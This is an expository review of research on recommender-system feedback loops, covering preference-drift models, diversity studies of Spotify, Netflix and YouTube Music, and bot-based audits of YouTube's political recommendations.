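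Individuals' interests can therefore narrow while those of the population as a whole do not, which is the reverse of the diversity paradox. A company that tracked only total demand for A and for B would notice no change, even though almost every customer had lost interest in one of them.

The narrowing occurs because the system keeps adjusting to interests that its own recommendations have changed. If it fixes the probability of showing A at the person's starting interest, someone who begins at 0.70 stays around 0.70, with a typical deviation of about 0.07. In this example, a perfectly accurate recommender narrows people's interests if it retrains after every display but leaves them roughly unchanged if it trains only once.

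*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule, with a list of numbers in place of *p*, to represent the mere-exposure effect, which is people's tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. The paper cites a review of 200 studies of the effect, but much of this research used meaningless stimuli, such as Japanese characters shown to people who could not read them. One experiment closer to advertising showed pictures of made-up products in different proportions. Each extra exposure raised ratings of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, or by 0.03 points if the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. These results support a pull toward familiar things, but they are not evidence that the pull stays constant over 2,000 displays.

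### Interests that grow without limit

In the two-item example, a display has the same effect whether or not the person likes the item. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), the effect depends on whether the person clicks. In the paper's simulation, interest in an item is a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by an amount δ, and a display without a click lowers it by δ. At μ = 1 the chance of a click is 73%, so with δ = 0.01 interest rises by an average of 0.0046 per display. At μ = −1 it falls by the same amount on average.

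Jiang and colleagues call a system degenerate when interests move arbitrarily far from their starting values. They measure the distance as the square root of the sum of squared changes across all items. Degeneracy is weak if the distance eventually exceeds any given limit but may shrink again, and strong if it eventually stays above any given limit. They prove that showing an item forever produces weak degeneracy if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. The result for strong degeneracy also requires that changes in interest at each step have a maximum size and that extreme interests become more extreme on average.

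The weak condition is so easy to meet that it includes people whose interests barely move. If δ is negative, a click lowers interest and a refusal raises it, which constantly pulls μ back toward zero. An improbable run of responses will eventually carry μ past any limit, which satisfies the definition, but with steps of 0.01 it would take longer than a human lifetime to reach even 1. Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half of their simulated items behaved this way. Interest goes to infinity only for items with a positive δ, although they write that it does so for every item.

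To separate the person's part in the loop from the system's, they first let the system show a single item forever. The system then has nothing left to select, so any runaway interest must come from the person's own responses. They call this effect an echo chamber and use "filter bubble" only for the system's selection of limited content. In their model, a recommender can speed up or slow down degeneration but cannot cause it, because δ is a fixed property of the person and the item.

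They then compared five recommenders, each showing five of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. One chose at random. An "oracle" was given the person's exact current interests and showed the top five items, while an "optimal oracle" showed the items with the highest δ. The other two, UCB and Thompson sampling, learned from clicks. UCB gives priority to items it has never shown, and Thompson sampling explores new items less. All except the random recommender soon narrowed to five items. Interests changed fastest under the optimal oracle, followed by the oracle, then the two recommenders that learned from clicks (Thompson sampling ahead of UCB), and slowest under random choice.

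Adding a little randomness to the oracle's ranking sped up the change, because it helped the system find items with a high δ. Larger amounts slowed the change. A bigger catalogue slowed the change under the random and learning recommenders but gave the two oracles more fast-moving items to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time. Such growth would let a system limit how often it shows each item. For example, a system that shows five items per step, and none more than ten times, needs a new item every two steps. In the simulation, growth with the square root of time stopped degeneration under random choice and nearly stopped it under UCB. Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time, and the two oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested.

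This remedy assumes that interest in one item does not affect interest in another. A video platform may add thousands of cat videos a day, but someone whose interest in cats has grown sharply will probably be very interested in the new ones too.

### Liking that outruns the system's estimate

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, made the same objection and built a model in which similar items share features. Most of them worked at Facebook. As in Hu, Koren and Volinsky's television recommender, each item has a list of numbers *x*, and the system keeps a matching list *u* for the person. Each round has four steps:

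1. The system gives every item a score *s* = *u*·*x* and predicts that the person will like it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).
2. It picks an item at random, with probability proportional to e^(β*s*). A higher β concentrates the choice on the top scores.
3. The person likes the item with a probability equal to the prediction plus γα*r*(*s*).
4. The system adjusts *u* to fit the response.

In the third step, γ is the person's sensitivity, between 0 and 1, and α is the predicted chance of the less likely response. The drift function *r*(*s*) = 2.33*s*e^(−*s*²) is positive for positive scores and negative for negative ones, and it fades when opinions are firm. For example, at a score of 0.5 the system predicts a 62% chance of liking, but with γ = 0.5 the true chance is 79%. The system receives more likes than predicted and raises the score, but the true chance of liking then exceeds the new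 prediction too.

A fixed point is a state that another round of the loop leaves unchanged. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items' features vary in every direction, the only fixed point is *u* = 0, where the person has no preferences. From any other start, the average update makes *u* longer in every round. If the features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score keeps its sign and grows in size, so liked items become more liked and disliked items more disliked. They call this preference amplification.

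The growth soon becomes too slow to matter. In a version with one item, one feature, a learning rate of 1 and γ = 0.5, the next step is 0.17 from a score of 0.5, but only 0.00002 from a score of 3, where the predicted chance of liking is already 95%.

A more basic weakness is that the third step defines a person's true liking by the system's estimate. If the system's initial estimate of someone's taste is wrong, the model changes the taste to match it. Curmei and colleagues criticise one earlier model for predicting unlimited interest and another for letting estimated preferences alter true preferences directly. The first criticism applies to Jiang and colleagues' model and the second to this one.

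Kalimeris and colleagues also ran simulations with 100,000 invented items and with film and song ratings. Recommendations concentrated on items that matched the system's first estimate of the person, and a higher β strengthened the effect. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* reaches a similar conclusion about a recommender that assumes its users' tastes are fixed when they drift. The more such a system exploits what already scores well, the more it can polarise preferences, although under some conditions it still learns what the population likes.

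In one simulation, 1% of a platform's items were problematic and the user was inclined to like them. Cutting their share to 0.1% did not stop the system from showing them more and more often, because similar but acceptable items acted as a "bridge" to them. Slowing the system's updates to *u* worked better.

The researchers could not feasibly change the learning rate on Facebook itself, so they tested a simpler measure on its video recommender. They identified people whose exposure over a week averaged more than 25% videos with probable borderline nudity, which broke no rules. For 37,000 of these people, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, leaving the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group and interacted with content up to 2% more. This suggests that the recommender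 had been showing people more of these videos than they wanted. The result is weak evidence for preference amplification, because the researchers did not measure interest. If people's taste for such videos had grown, one would also expect them to interact less when the videos became scarce.

### Any mildly liked item can become a favourite

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models people whose preferences move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. A person's preference *p* and each item *q* are vectors of length 1, and the person's affinity for the item is *p*·*q*, which ranges from −1 to 1. Seeing the item changes the preference to *p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*, rescaled to length 1. The constant η sets how impressionable the person is.

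If the system shows one item repeatedly, each display divides the tangent of the angle between person and item by 1 + η. If η is 0.05, someone who starts 60 degrees from the item, with an affinity of 0.5, is 33 degrees away after 20 displays, with an affinity of 0.84. After 50 displays the affinity is 0.99. Someone who starts with a negative affinity converges on the exact opposite of the item.

If a person's interests drift toward what they are shown, a recommender can earn excellent ratings by repeatedly showing them anything they mildly like. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings under this strategy stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. High ratings would then be poor evidence that a system had found what suited someone, because almost any item from the half of the catalogue they at least mildly like would produce them.

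Earlier researchers found that, under the same rule, showing everyone the same content splits a population into two opposed camps. If a personalised system instead always shows each person the item nearest their tastes, people's tastes converge on the items. With a catalogue of ten items, 1,000 people with distinct tastes end up with at most ten different tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse". The population can still look varied, but people who began near the same item have become alike.

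They argue that a recommender should aim to leave preferences unchanged. Repeatedly showing the item closest to a person's taste fails because it still pulls their taste toward that item. A random mix of items can succeed if the system sets the probabilities so that the pulls balance around the person's original taste, much as fixing the probability did in the two-item example. This requires a good estimate of the original taste and a catalogue with suitable items on different sides of it. Their main proof also assumes that people become less impressionable over time. A system that succeeded would also prevent welcome changes.

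Standard measures such as engagement and diversity may fail to detect steering. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that suggested only items in the direction a simulated person's taste was already moving. It did worse than a standard method for people with fixed tastes, but when tastes followed what people saw, it achieved higher engagement and more diverse consumption because it kept leading them to something else.

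### When repetition causes boredom

All these models make repetition attractive, at least for items a person already likes. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that repetition makes an item less enjoyable. Each item has a satiation level that rises when the person consumes it and fades when the person does something else. Each step changes the level from *S* to γ(*S* + 1) if the person consumes the item and to γ*S* if not. Enjoyment is *b* − λ*S*, where *b* is enjoyment of the item when fresh. If *b* = λ = 3 and γ = 0.5, playing a fresh song four times in a row gives enjoyment of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. If the person then stops playing it, the enjoyment it would give climbs back toward 3.

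If all items share these numbers, a recommender that always picks the most enjoyable item of the moment will cycle through the whole catalogue, and Liu and colleagues prove that no other schedule does better. Jiang and colleagues' oracle also shows what the person currently likes most, but it narrows to five items because people in that model respond differently to repetition. When the numbers vary between items, this policy can keep repeating a strong favourite that would give more pleasure after a rest.

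Experiments confirm that people tire of things quickly. In studies that Curmei and colleagues review, ratings of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening, and ratings of paintings fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. *CIRS* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that overexposure also harmed users' experience on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Drift and boredom may both occur, at different stages. *Ex2Vec* (2023) describes liking that rises over the first exposures, as people notice details they had missed, and falls once they have had enough. A platform would then need to know how many repetitions it takes to reach the peak.

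Interest may also return to a personal baseline whatever the system shows, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. When Curmei and colleagues added this pull toward a baseline to the mere-exposure rule, simulated preferences drifted less far. In another of their models, people respond to surprise. An item that is better than expected attracts them until their expectations catch up, and then their interest collapses. Interest therefore swings repeatedly between enthusiasm and boredom, a pattern for which Curmei and colleagues know of no evidence in psychology.

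### When poorly served people leave

Data can also appear to show a change in preferences when only the mix of users has changed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. At each step, users in Group 1 have a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and users in Group 2 have a 50% chance. A newcomer replaces each user who receives none and leaves. The probability that the newcomer belongs to Group 1 equals that group's current share of users.

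If *g* is Group 1's share, its expected share after one step is *g* − 0.1*g*(1 − *g*). By this formula, the share falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten steps and 11% after 20, and it continues toward zero. The proportion of users who receive a recommendation rises from 45% to 49%. To the company, the service would appear to be improving and users' tastes would appear to be shifting, although nobody's taste had changed and neither group was better served.

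Most of this decline depends on the assumption that newcomers resemble current users. If half of all newcomers came from Group 1, its share would settle at about 45%. But the example also keeps the 40% and 50% chances constant. A real system that retrained on less and less data about Group 1 might serve it worse each time, so its users would leave faster.

### Data that could test the assumptions

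Each result depends on an assumption about people that researchers could test.

| Result | Assumption behind it | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest grows without limit (Jiang and colleagues) | Clicking an item always makes the next click likelier | Responses to one item over months, with the number of displays set at random |
| Scores grow in every round (Kalimeris and colleagues) | People like positively scored items more than the system predicts | Ratings of randomly chosen items, compared with predictions made beforehand |
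| A mildly liked item becomes a favourite (Dean and Morgenstern) | Even slight liking pulls taste toward an item | Ratings of other items before and after repeated displays of one |
| Greedy choice produces variety (Liu and colleagues) | Enjoyment recovers with rest | Ratings after breaks of different lengths |
| One group almost disappears (De Pasquale and colleagues) | Newcomers resemble current users | Records of everyone who joined, including those who left |

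*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption of fixed tastes in a small experiment. Paid online participants read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each comic on a 9-point scale. 40 people were randomly assigned to read the series in rotation, and 38 to read all ten comics from one series before moving to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so if tastes were fixed, each series should have received about the same average rating in both groups, but three of the five did not. The largest gap was 0.57 points, for a liberal political series that people rated higher in rotation.

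These results do not establish a lasting change in taste, since the whole session took less than 30 minutes. Tiredness or contrast with the previous series could also have affected ratings in the blocked order, where all ten comics from a series came at one stage of the session. The averages also combined two groups that responded in opposite ways. People who read comics less than daily rated every series higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points, while daily readers rated every series higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. There were only 33 daily readers, but if the difference is real, a model that gives everyone the same response to repetition will be wrong about at least one group.

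## Music and podcast listening on Spotify

In 2020, researchers from Spotify and several universities published two studies of what people played. One compared listening led by recommendations with listening that people directed themselves, and the other randomly assigned people to two kinds of podcast recommendation. Both describe Spotify in 2018 and 2019.

### Scoring the variety of a person's music

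Someone who plays two Beatles songs and someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant have both played two songs, but the second person's listening is more varied. To capture that difference, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, represented each song as a vector of 40 numbers. Spotify had produced these vectors by applying word2vec, a method for finding related words, to more than 850 million playlists. Songs that often appeared in the same playlists got similar vectors.

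Anderson and colleagues averaged the vectors of everything a person played, then used cosine similarity to compare the direction of each play's vector with that average. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Someone who plays a single song therefore scores 1. Someone who splits their plays equally between two songs whose vectors are at right angles scores 0.71, because the average lies 45 degrees from each. A lower score means more varied listening. They call people with low scores generalists and people with high scores specialists.

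A study of Spotify listening used records of about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million people in July 2019. It mostly looked at paying subscribers, who can choose songs freely. Each person got one score for how varied their "organic" listening was, such as searches and their own playlists, and another for their "programmed" listening, such as radio and personalised playlists. For the vast majority of people, programmed listening was less varied.

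People's overall scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. Anderson and colleagues compared people whose listening became more varied over that year with people whose listening narrowed. The first group played relatively more from their own collections and less from every programmed source. The researchers conclude that people become more varied by shifting away from recommendations, but the comparison they report uses only plays from July 2019. If the first group already used fewer recommendations in 2018, there may have been no shift.

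Spotify had a commercial reason to care about varied listening. Among the most active users of the free service, extreme generalists were 35 percentage points more likely than extreme specialists to be paying subscribers a year later.

### Why the direction of cause is unclear

Recommendations may narrow what people play. People may also choose recommendations when they want more of the same, and search for themselves when they want a change. Anderson and colleagues mention both possibilities and do not claim to have settled the question.

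Specialists might also rely on recommendations more because the recommendations suit them better. A one-week experiment in the same paper supports this idea. It involved 540,000 users of the free service who played playlists devoted to a decade, such as the 1980s. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste instead of by popularity raised plays by 26% among specialists and 10% among generalists. The researchers did not report whether either ranking changed the variety of users' listening.

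Kim, Askin and Evans (2024), in *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration*, found that people listened to more diverse music when they travelled and during the COVID-19 lockdowns. If a disrupted routine also makes someone search for music more often, variety and searching will rise together even if recommendations have no effect.

Programmed listening is also a very broad category, because it includes playlists that human editors compile. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of the French service Deezer, separated editors' recommendations from algorithmic ones. According to CNRS News, people who often followed Deezer's algorithm heard a wider variety of music, and less popular music, than most FM stations play. Those who preferred editors' recommendations concentrated more on successful artists.

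Programmed listening can look narrow because of how the score is calculated. Four songs whose vectors are at right angles to one another, played once each, give a score of 0.50, while two such songs give 0.71. Someone with the same taste in both settings could therefore seem more specialised in the one where they played fewer songs. Anderson and colleagues adjust for the number of plays in other analyses but describe no such adjustment for this comparison.

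Following people for longer is not enough to show that a recommender narrows their choices, because diversity can decline without it. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) cites an early long-run measurement, from the film site MovieLens in 2014, as showing that collaborative filtering reduces content diversity over time. But the simulated Last.fm listeners also listened to a narrower range of music over time when none of them followed recommendations.

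### Two weeks of podcast recommendations

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, avoided self-selection by assigning recommendations at random. Their experiment ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and included 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. Every user saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen.

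For each of 405,401 people, a neural network used music history and demographic details to choose the ten podcasts on the shelf. The other 447,536 people saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age bracket and country. Spotify did not update either list during the experiment, and it hid the shelf once a person played or followed any podcast. The experiment therefore measured how recommendations affect behaviour but contained no feedback loop.

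Personalisation raised the average number of podcasts streamed per person by 29%, from 0.077 to about 0.099. The increase came from people who would otherwise have played none. Holtz and colleagues estimate that people who would have played podcasts with either list played slightly fewer with the personalised one.

They measured each listener's diversity by Shannon entropy across Spotify's 13 podcast categories. If *s* is the share of a person's listening in a category, the entropy is the sum of −*s* ln *s* over all categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between comedy and news scores 0.69. The apparent effect of personalisation depends on who is included:

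| People compared | Entropy with personalised recommendations |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the experiment | 21% higher |
| Only those who played a podcast | 11.5% lower |
| Those who would have played one with either list (estimated) | 0.07 lower |

The first figure is positive mainly because people who play nothing score 0, so attracting new listeners raises the average. The paper's abstract presents the 11.5% fall as an effect of the treatment, but the researchers acknowledge in the text that it is not causal. Personalisation drew in extra listeners, so the two groups of listeners contained different kinds of people. The last estimate corrects for this by comparing similar listeners, provided that age, gender and account age are enough to identify who would have listened anyway.

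Even that estimate may partly reflect how podcasts are labelled. A person who plays one podcast tagged as both comedy and news gets the same diversity score, 0.69, as a person who plays one of each. Holtz and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall in diversity came from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags. The number of tags matters because the people drawn in by personalisation played only about 1.5 podcasts each.

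Differences between listeners grew. A measure of how much each listener's mix of categories differed from their group's average mix rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. Demand also spread more evenly across individual podcasts, with the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 falling from 0.692 to 0.642. As in the drift example with two items, individuals' listening could narrow while the population's did not, although here the lists never adapted to anyone's responses.

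During the experiment, people with personalised recommendations also played 10% more podcasts from outside the app's home screen. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may therefore affect preferences. More simply, some people may have found a podcast on the shelf and later returned to it through search or their library.

The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. In an appendix, the researchers conclude that short exposure to personalised recommendations does not affect long-term listening. They followed users until 17 July, but Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May, so they could compare users who had been offered it with users who had not for only the first few weeks of follow-up.

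Longer exposure might have more lasting effects. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024) gave 110 people daily recommendations of varied electronic music for 12 weeks. They report that the recommendations may have made people more open to the genre. Unlike Holtz and colleagues, they asked participants directly about their attitudes.

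### Why studies get opposite results

The podcast results are the reverse of what Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) described in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a study of how recommenders affect sales diversity. Fleder and Hosanagar argue that recommenders can introduce each person to new products but often push similar people toward the same ones. Individual diversity can then rise while collective diversity falls, which is the diversity paradox of the later simulations. Lee and Hosanagar found broadly the same pattern in a randomised experiment on a retail site.

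Holtz and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to measurement, since they counted categories and earlier researchers usually counted products. If someone replaces one comedy podcast and one news podcast with five about true crime, they listen to more podcasts, but their category entropy falls from 0.69 to 0. This difference in measurement could explain the opposite findings on individuals, but not those on collective demand, because the Gini coefficient for individual podcasts also fell.

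The comparison group is a more likely reason for that. The retail experiment compared having a recommender with not having one. On Spotify, the comparison group saw ten popular podcasts, the same ten for everyone of the same gender, age bracket and country. Almost any personalised system would spread demand more widely than that. The same neural network might have concentrated demand relative to a comparison group that received no recommendations.

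The type of recommender also matters. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to data from two million Netflix users in the United States, who had about 7,000 titles to choose from. They then estimated the effect of replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one. They measured how concentrated viewing was with both the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing. The HHI is 0.25 if four titles share all viewing equally and 1 if a single title accounts for all of it.

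| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Researchers used a model to estimate that matrix factorisation, an older recommendation method, would concentrate viewing far more than Netflix's current system does. Results from older recommenders may therefore not apply to newer ones. However, the researchers used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation. They checked the model against a randomised experiment that showed some titles more often and others less, and its predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the real results.

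The table also shows that, with popularity-based recommendations, the HHI rises by 42.5% while the Gini falls slightly, although both measure the concentration of the same viewing. The HHI squares each title's share, which gives the biggest titles most of the weight, whereas the Gini depends on differences between all pairs of titles, most of which are small.

A large catalogue can encourage people to play more songs, which increases the overlap in their listening by chance. Two people who each pick 10 songs at random from 100 will share one on average, but if they each pick 20, they will share four. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) adjusted for this overlap when studying people who started using Spotify, and found that adopting the service made their listening less alike. The effect grew over time.

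The recommender can also change the catalogue. Schnidman (2025), in *Playing to the Algorithm*, built an economic model of the music industry and estimated that fewer songs would reach the market if Spotify recommended music at random. The songs that reached it would be 33 seconds longer on average and more varied in length. Studies that treat the supply of songs as fixed miss this effect.

### Newer evidence from streaming services

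The largest recent experiment supports Holtz and colleagues on collective demand. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.6 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender from before the experiment, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. All the researchers worked at Netflix.

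With the improved recommender, the HHI fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles toward moderately popular ones, and the least popular half gained almost nothing. The researchers suggest that niche titles generate too little data for better algorithms to match them to viewers, and that few people would rank them first anyway.

The average number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%, and total viewing time rose by 0.37%. Viewing did not narrow by the simplest measure, the number of titles, but Aridor and colleagues did not report whether the extra titles belonged to new genres. Netflix viewers could have played more titles from fewer genres, just as podcast listeners could have played more shows from fewer categories. The experiment also compared two versions of a recommender, so it cannot show the effects of repeated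 retraining.

Survey evidence from France also points toward broader consumption. The preprint *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) matched users of streaming platforms with similar non-users in a 2018 survey. It estimated that using the platforms added 0.2 genres for music, 0.6 for films and 1.2 for television series. These figures combine the effect of recommendations with that of having a huge catalogue at home. Matching also cannot rule out that people with broader tastes were more likely to subscribe.

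YouTube Music provides more direct evidence of a loop. Its ranking model trains continuously on four weeks of logged data. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several changes to the model on the app's homepage. When the researchers raised the scores of new releases, the app showed those releases much more often at first, but the increase vanished within days. Engagement with new releases did not change significantly over the two-week test.

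Ranganathan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model being retrained on data in which people saw the promoted songs without playing them, which lowered the songs' scores. But the homepage also has separate rules that demote overexposed items, and these act faster than the model, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from retraining.

Another test corrected for the effect of an item's position on the screen. Familiar music often appears at the top of the homepage, where people are more likely to click whatever they see. The researchers trained the model to estimate this advantage, then left it out when ranking. Engagement with music that was new to the listener rose by 4.7% and artist diversity by 0.8%, with no significant change in overall homepage engagement. This suggests that the preference for familiar music estimated by the earlier model was partly an effect of the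 homepage layout. However, engagement with songs and albums in their first week after release fell by 3.4%. Ranganathan and colleagues think that new releases by popular artists had benefited from the position bias.

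## YouTube recommendations and political views

The Spotify and Netflix studies measured what people played, whereas critics of YouTube claim that its recommendations change what people believe. In a 2018 New York Times article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube's algorithm seemed to "constantly up the stakes". She reported that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, Hillary Clinton videos led to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

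This "rabbit hole" claim is that YouTube recommends more extreme videos as someone keeps watching, that the person watches what the site recommends, and that those videos push the person's political views toward an extreme. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish rabbit holes from filter bubbles, which need only a steady supply of videos the viewer already agrees with, even if those videos are mild.

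YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the change had cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Almost all the evidence that separates the algorithm's influence from the viewer's dates from after that change, so it cannot show whether Tufekci was right in 2018.

### Bots that follow every suggestion

Outsiders cannot see YouTube's logs, so many researchers audit the site with bots, also called sock puppets, which watch chosen videos and record what YouTube recommends. In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 bots. Each bot watched 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds each. The researchers checked which well-known partisans were followed by the people who tweeted each video, and used this to score the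 video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right).

The homepage recommendations closely matched the videos the bots were trained on. The top recommendation was very right 65.5% of the time for bots trained on very-right videos, and very left 58% of the time for bots trained on very-left videos.

Each bot then started from one of the training videos and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. The average score of the very-right videos that the very-right bots watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79, and the corresponding average for the very-left bots went from −0.75 to −0.79. These changes are tiny, but the averages include only videos from the bot's own category, which on the right starts at 0.6, so they cannot show whether the full sequence of videos drifted toward the centre.

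Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the bots received at least one. The lists are broad, with "Socialist" as a category alongside "QAnon" and "WhiteIdentitarian", so a listed channel is not necessarily extremist.

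A smaller audit from October 2021, the Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube’s Filter Bubble Problem is Worse for Fox News Viewers*, describes a stronger bubble. After a user watched Fox News videos, 90 of the next 100 recommendations were from Fox. For a user who began with MSNBC, 14 of the first 20 recommendations were from MSNBC, but 46 of the remaining 80 were from Fox. The group found no evidence that the recommendations became more radical.

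Researchers who have audited the algorithm disagree about which side it favours. Haroon and colleagues concluded that it leans right, partly because bots trained on an even mix of very-left and very-right videos got right-leaning homepages. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, ran 360 bots and found that the algorithm pulled them away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right. Ibrahim and colleagues labelled videos using earlier researchers' classifications of channels, while Haroon and colleagues scored each video by its Twitter audience.

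Unlike people, all these bots accept whatever the site suggests for at least part of the test. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) simulated users who get different amounts of value from different items. Blindly following the recommendations led to niche, extreme content. But when the simulated users had a choice, they rarely picked such content because most of them got little value from it. The recommender could then learn to show it less.

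### Comparing a bot with the person it copies

To tell whether recommendations make someone's viewing more partisan, one has to estimate what that person would have watched otherwise. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, began with the recorded viewing of real Americans. For each person, the procedure was as follows:

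1. Four bots watch the same 60 videos that the person watched, in the same order, so YouTube has the same evidence about each bot.
2. One bot goes on to watch the next 60 videos that the person really watched.
3. The other three choose their next 60 videos by rule. One always takes the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picks at random from the sidebar, and one picks at random from the homepage.

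The researchers then subtract the partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos from that of the person's videos, and attribute the difference to the person's own preferences.

The experiment covered 125 people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right news. For people with centrist histories, the four bots differed little. For far-right viewers, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched, and the gap was wider for heavier viewers of far-right content. Homepage recommendations were the most moderate. The gap did not change meaningfully over the 60 videos, which is evidence against the idea that recommendations lead viewers to increasingly extreme videos. A further test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

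This design uses the person's tastes at the sixtieth video as its baseline. By then, the person might have followed YouTube's recommendations for years. If those recommendations had moved their taste to the right, the subtraction would count the result as the person's own preference. The experiment therefore tests whether the recommender pushed people further in early 2023, and provides little evidence about how they came to like far-right videos.

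Records from real users show that the bots' moderating effect is compatible with the strong bubbles in the audits. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) logged both what YouTube recommended and what people watched. Among very conservative users, the average slant of news and political videos was 0.35 for those recommended and 0.59 for those watched, where 0 is neutral. An audit would compare 0.35 with 0 and find a bubble. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare recommendations with what the person chose, so by their method the gap between 0.35 and 0.59 would count as moderation.

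The bots' histories also differ. Haroon and colleagues trained theirs only on political videos of a single leaning, though few people watch nothing else. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), a study of French election news, the bots had no history. They picked one news video at random and let autoplay choose the next four. YouTube's recommendations may also respond to what people read on other websites, a factor most audits leave out. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a test in which bots record YouTube's homepage recommendations, visit partisan news sites, and then check whether the recommendations have changed.

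Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long YouTube's recommendations take to adjust when a viewer's habits change. Their bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 videos, then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate content. After roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar suggestions looked like those for a centrist. The homepage's average slant became neutral at about the same point, but a few far-right videos kept appearing there until the test ended after 90 videos. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the sidebar adjusted just as quickly, but the homepage took longer.

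Participants in Yu and colleagues' study watched fewer than 100 videos each, on average, over four weeks. At that pace, the thirty videos needed for the switch would take a person more than a week to watch. The bots did several months' worth of viewing in two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not rule out that YouTube reacts differently to viewing at a normal pace.

### Four experiments on an imitation of YouTube

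Bots have no opinions, so Liu and colleagues used human participants to test how recommendations affect political attitudes. They built a site that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments, the first on gun control and the other three on the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey and returned about a week later to watch an opening video. They then chose each further video from four suggestions, up to a total of five, and answered the survey again. Some participants got balanced lists, with two videos from each side of the issue. Others got slanted lists, with three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the opposite side. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

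Slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos among those chosen by 6 percentage points for liberals and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points. This is less than the 25-point difference between the first two lists because the slant depends on the last video watched. Anyone who picks the one opposing video is then offered three more from that side. A random clicker would choose a video from the original side 75% of the time at the first choice, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%, an average of 62%.

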